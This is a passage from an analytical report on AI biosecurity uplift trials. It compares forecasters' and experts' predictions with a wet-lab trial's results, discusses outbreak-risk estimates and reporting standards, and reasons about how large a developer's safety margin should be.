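Researchers can also extend a result by asking people who know the field. In August 2025, when the laboratory trial was nearing its end, Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, all of whom answered before the results were available.

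The table gives median predictions for the share of each group that would complete the core tasks. The differences and ratios are calculated from those medians.

| Forecasters | Control group | Model group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

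The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Forecasters as a whole expected far too many novices to succeed with a model. Even the superforecasters' error is hard to explain by chance, since they predicted 16% and four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%.

Their forecasts of the ratio fit the trial's result better, because its interval is wide enough to include a doubling of the success rate. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, but their medians imply a ratio of 1.3, close to the later statistical estimate of 1.32. They may have estimated the models' effect fairly well while badly misjudging novices' ability.

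This is a reason to be careful with experts' extrapolations. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn, and they can't work out from their knowledge of viruses how many beginners will finish in 156 hours. The researchers who designed the trial expected even more success than the median forecaster. Hong and colleagues also cite evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science. But Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between their groups are noisy, and one trial can't show that superforecasters are generally better at forecasting results like these.

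After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the model group would succeed in a 2026 repeat with newer models, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran only from 6% to 7.5%, so the forecasters largely agreed, but the result of a repeat is less predictable than that narrow range suggests. If the true rate were 7%, chance alone could put the result for a group of 77 people anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The forecasters may also have moved their predictions too close to the one result they had just seen.

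### From uplift to the risk of an outbreak

Forecasters in the same survey estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3% before they knew the trial's results. In the follow-up three months later, which 65 of the original 77 completed, the median was 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

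The forecasters also considered hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial. If 25% of people succeeded with a model and 5% without, their median forecast of the risk was 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with a model, it was 1.3%. Compared with the forecast of 0.3% at a 5% success rate, both figures imply that each extra percentage point of success in the trial adds about 0.02 percentage points to the risk.

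Most respondents thought that success in the eight-week trial was strongly correlated with the ability to make an influenza virus over several months. This extrapolation rests on opinion, because nobody has run the longer trial. The forecasts became more alike in the follow-up, after respondents had seen both the results and each other's answers, so some of that agreement may come from respondents copying one another rather than from the results.

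In an earlier survey, forecasters made the opposite kind of error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covers 46 experts and 22 leading general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect AI to match such a team until after 2030, but further testing found that models had already done so.

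Forecasters therefore expected success on a benchmark too late and success by novices in a laboratory too early. No single correction, such as halving every estimate, would fix both errors.

The conditional forecasts are also hard to use for converting a result into a level of risk. The earlier panel's answers would put the risk near 1.5%, since a model had already matched the virologists. Yet the later survey, taken after that result, had a starting median of 0.3%. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because the later one had a different panel and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. But forecasters may raise their estimates less after an event than they said beforehand they would.

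The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had protections against users bypassing safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The risk from a given amount of uplift depends partly on these measures, which an uplift trial doesn't test.

### Reporting time and access

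Readers need to know the conditions behind a result to extend it properly. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often leave out even the basics: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Paskov and colleagues call for clear statements of a task's limits, the tools available to the control group, participants' skill with AI, and the model version, though they don't set out a fixed checklist. Where security prevents publication, they suggest giving fuller details to a restricted audience.

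The 28-criterion checklist in McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers benchmarks, and they warn that meeting it is not sufficient for an uplift trial. In an appendix, they provisionally advise researchers running such trials to report which models participants had, how much training and earlier experience with AI they had, whether safeguards were on, what extra tools were available, and how the control group was kept away from AI.

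The appendix advises researchers to state a trial's limitations and gives duration as an example, because people might learn very different amounts from AI over days than over weeks or months. It doesn't specifically require them to report hours worked, calendar days, query caps or actual use. The standard is firmer about time for benchmarks, where its template for comparing a model's score with human experts includes a space for how long the experts had and what resources they could use.

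*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard only to the benchmarks in three developers' reports from spring 2025. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) includes transparency and repeatability as one of five principles for the trials themselves.

To extend a success curve, a reader would also need the date of each success and the number of people still working at that point. To judge the effect of a cap, they would need the number of people who reached it. These figures contain no information about how to make a weapon, so security is a weak reason to omit them.

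### How large a safety margin should be

A safety margin is the gap that a developer leaves between the uplift it measures and the level it considers dangerous. The margin allows for what the trial did not test, including longer periods, more skilful use, newer models and better tools. Anthropic in effect applied one in 2025, when it adopted stricter protections for Opus 4 even though the measured uplift ratio was slightly below its limit.

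A cautious developer could set one part of the margin statistically, by using the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval, 2.35, instead of its central estimate of 1.32. This allows for chance under the trial's own conditions. The other parts of the margin need assumptions from outside the trial.

If the developer multiplies 1.32 by 1.5 for more skilful users and by another 1.5 for newer models, the result is about 3.0. If both factors are 1.2, it is about 1.9. Only the first result exceeds 2.8, the limit Anthropic used for written plans, and would therefore require action. The trial provides no evidence about which factors are right. Multiplying them may also count the same improvement twice, since users may need less skill with a better model.

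Time is even harder to include because the direction of the correction depends on the measure. If a model doubles the weekly success rate, extending the period from eight weeks to a year lowers the risk ratio from 1.9 to 1.6 but raises the difference between the groups from 6 percentage points to 23. A developer that measures danger by the ratio would need no extra margin for time, while one that counts the additional people who succeed would need to multiply its result by almost four.

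The margin must also cover the time it takes to build safeguards. In his lessons for METR, Righetti argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because recent filters probably took teams of engineers months to build. If a filter takes six months to build and the latest trial result is eight months old, the margin has to allow for 14 months of model progress.

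The acceptable risk in the meantime depends on whether the developer can reverse its decision. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable for a closed model if misuse is unlikely, since the company can tighten its safeguards after a worrying trial. A company can't do that once it has published a model's weights, so an open-weight release needs a larger safety margin even when the measured uplift is the same.

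A larger margin has drawbacks too. Filters that block dangerous questions also block some legitimate scientists. Paskov and colleagues warn that weak evidence can lead to unnecessary burdens as well as false confidence. People who agree on a trial's results can still disagree about how many legitimate scientists it is acceptable to block for a small reduction in the chance of an epidemic.

The size of a safety margin will always be a judgement, but a developer can set it before seeing the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* already advises developers to say whether they set their benchmark thresholds before or after running the test. If they also said this about their safety margins, it would be harder to shrink a margin when a trial comes close to the limit.
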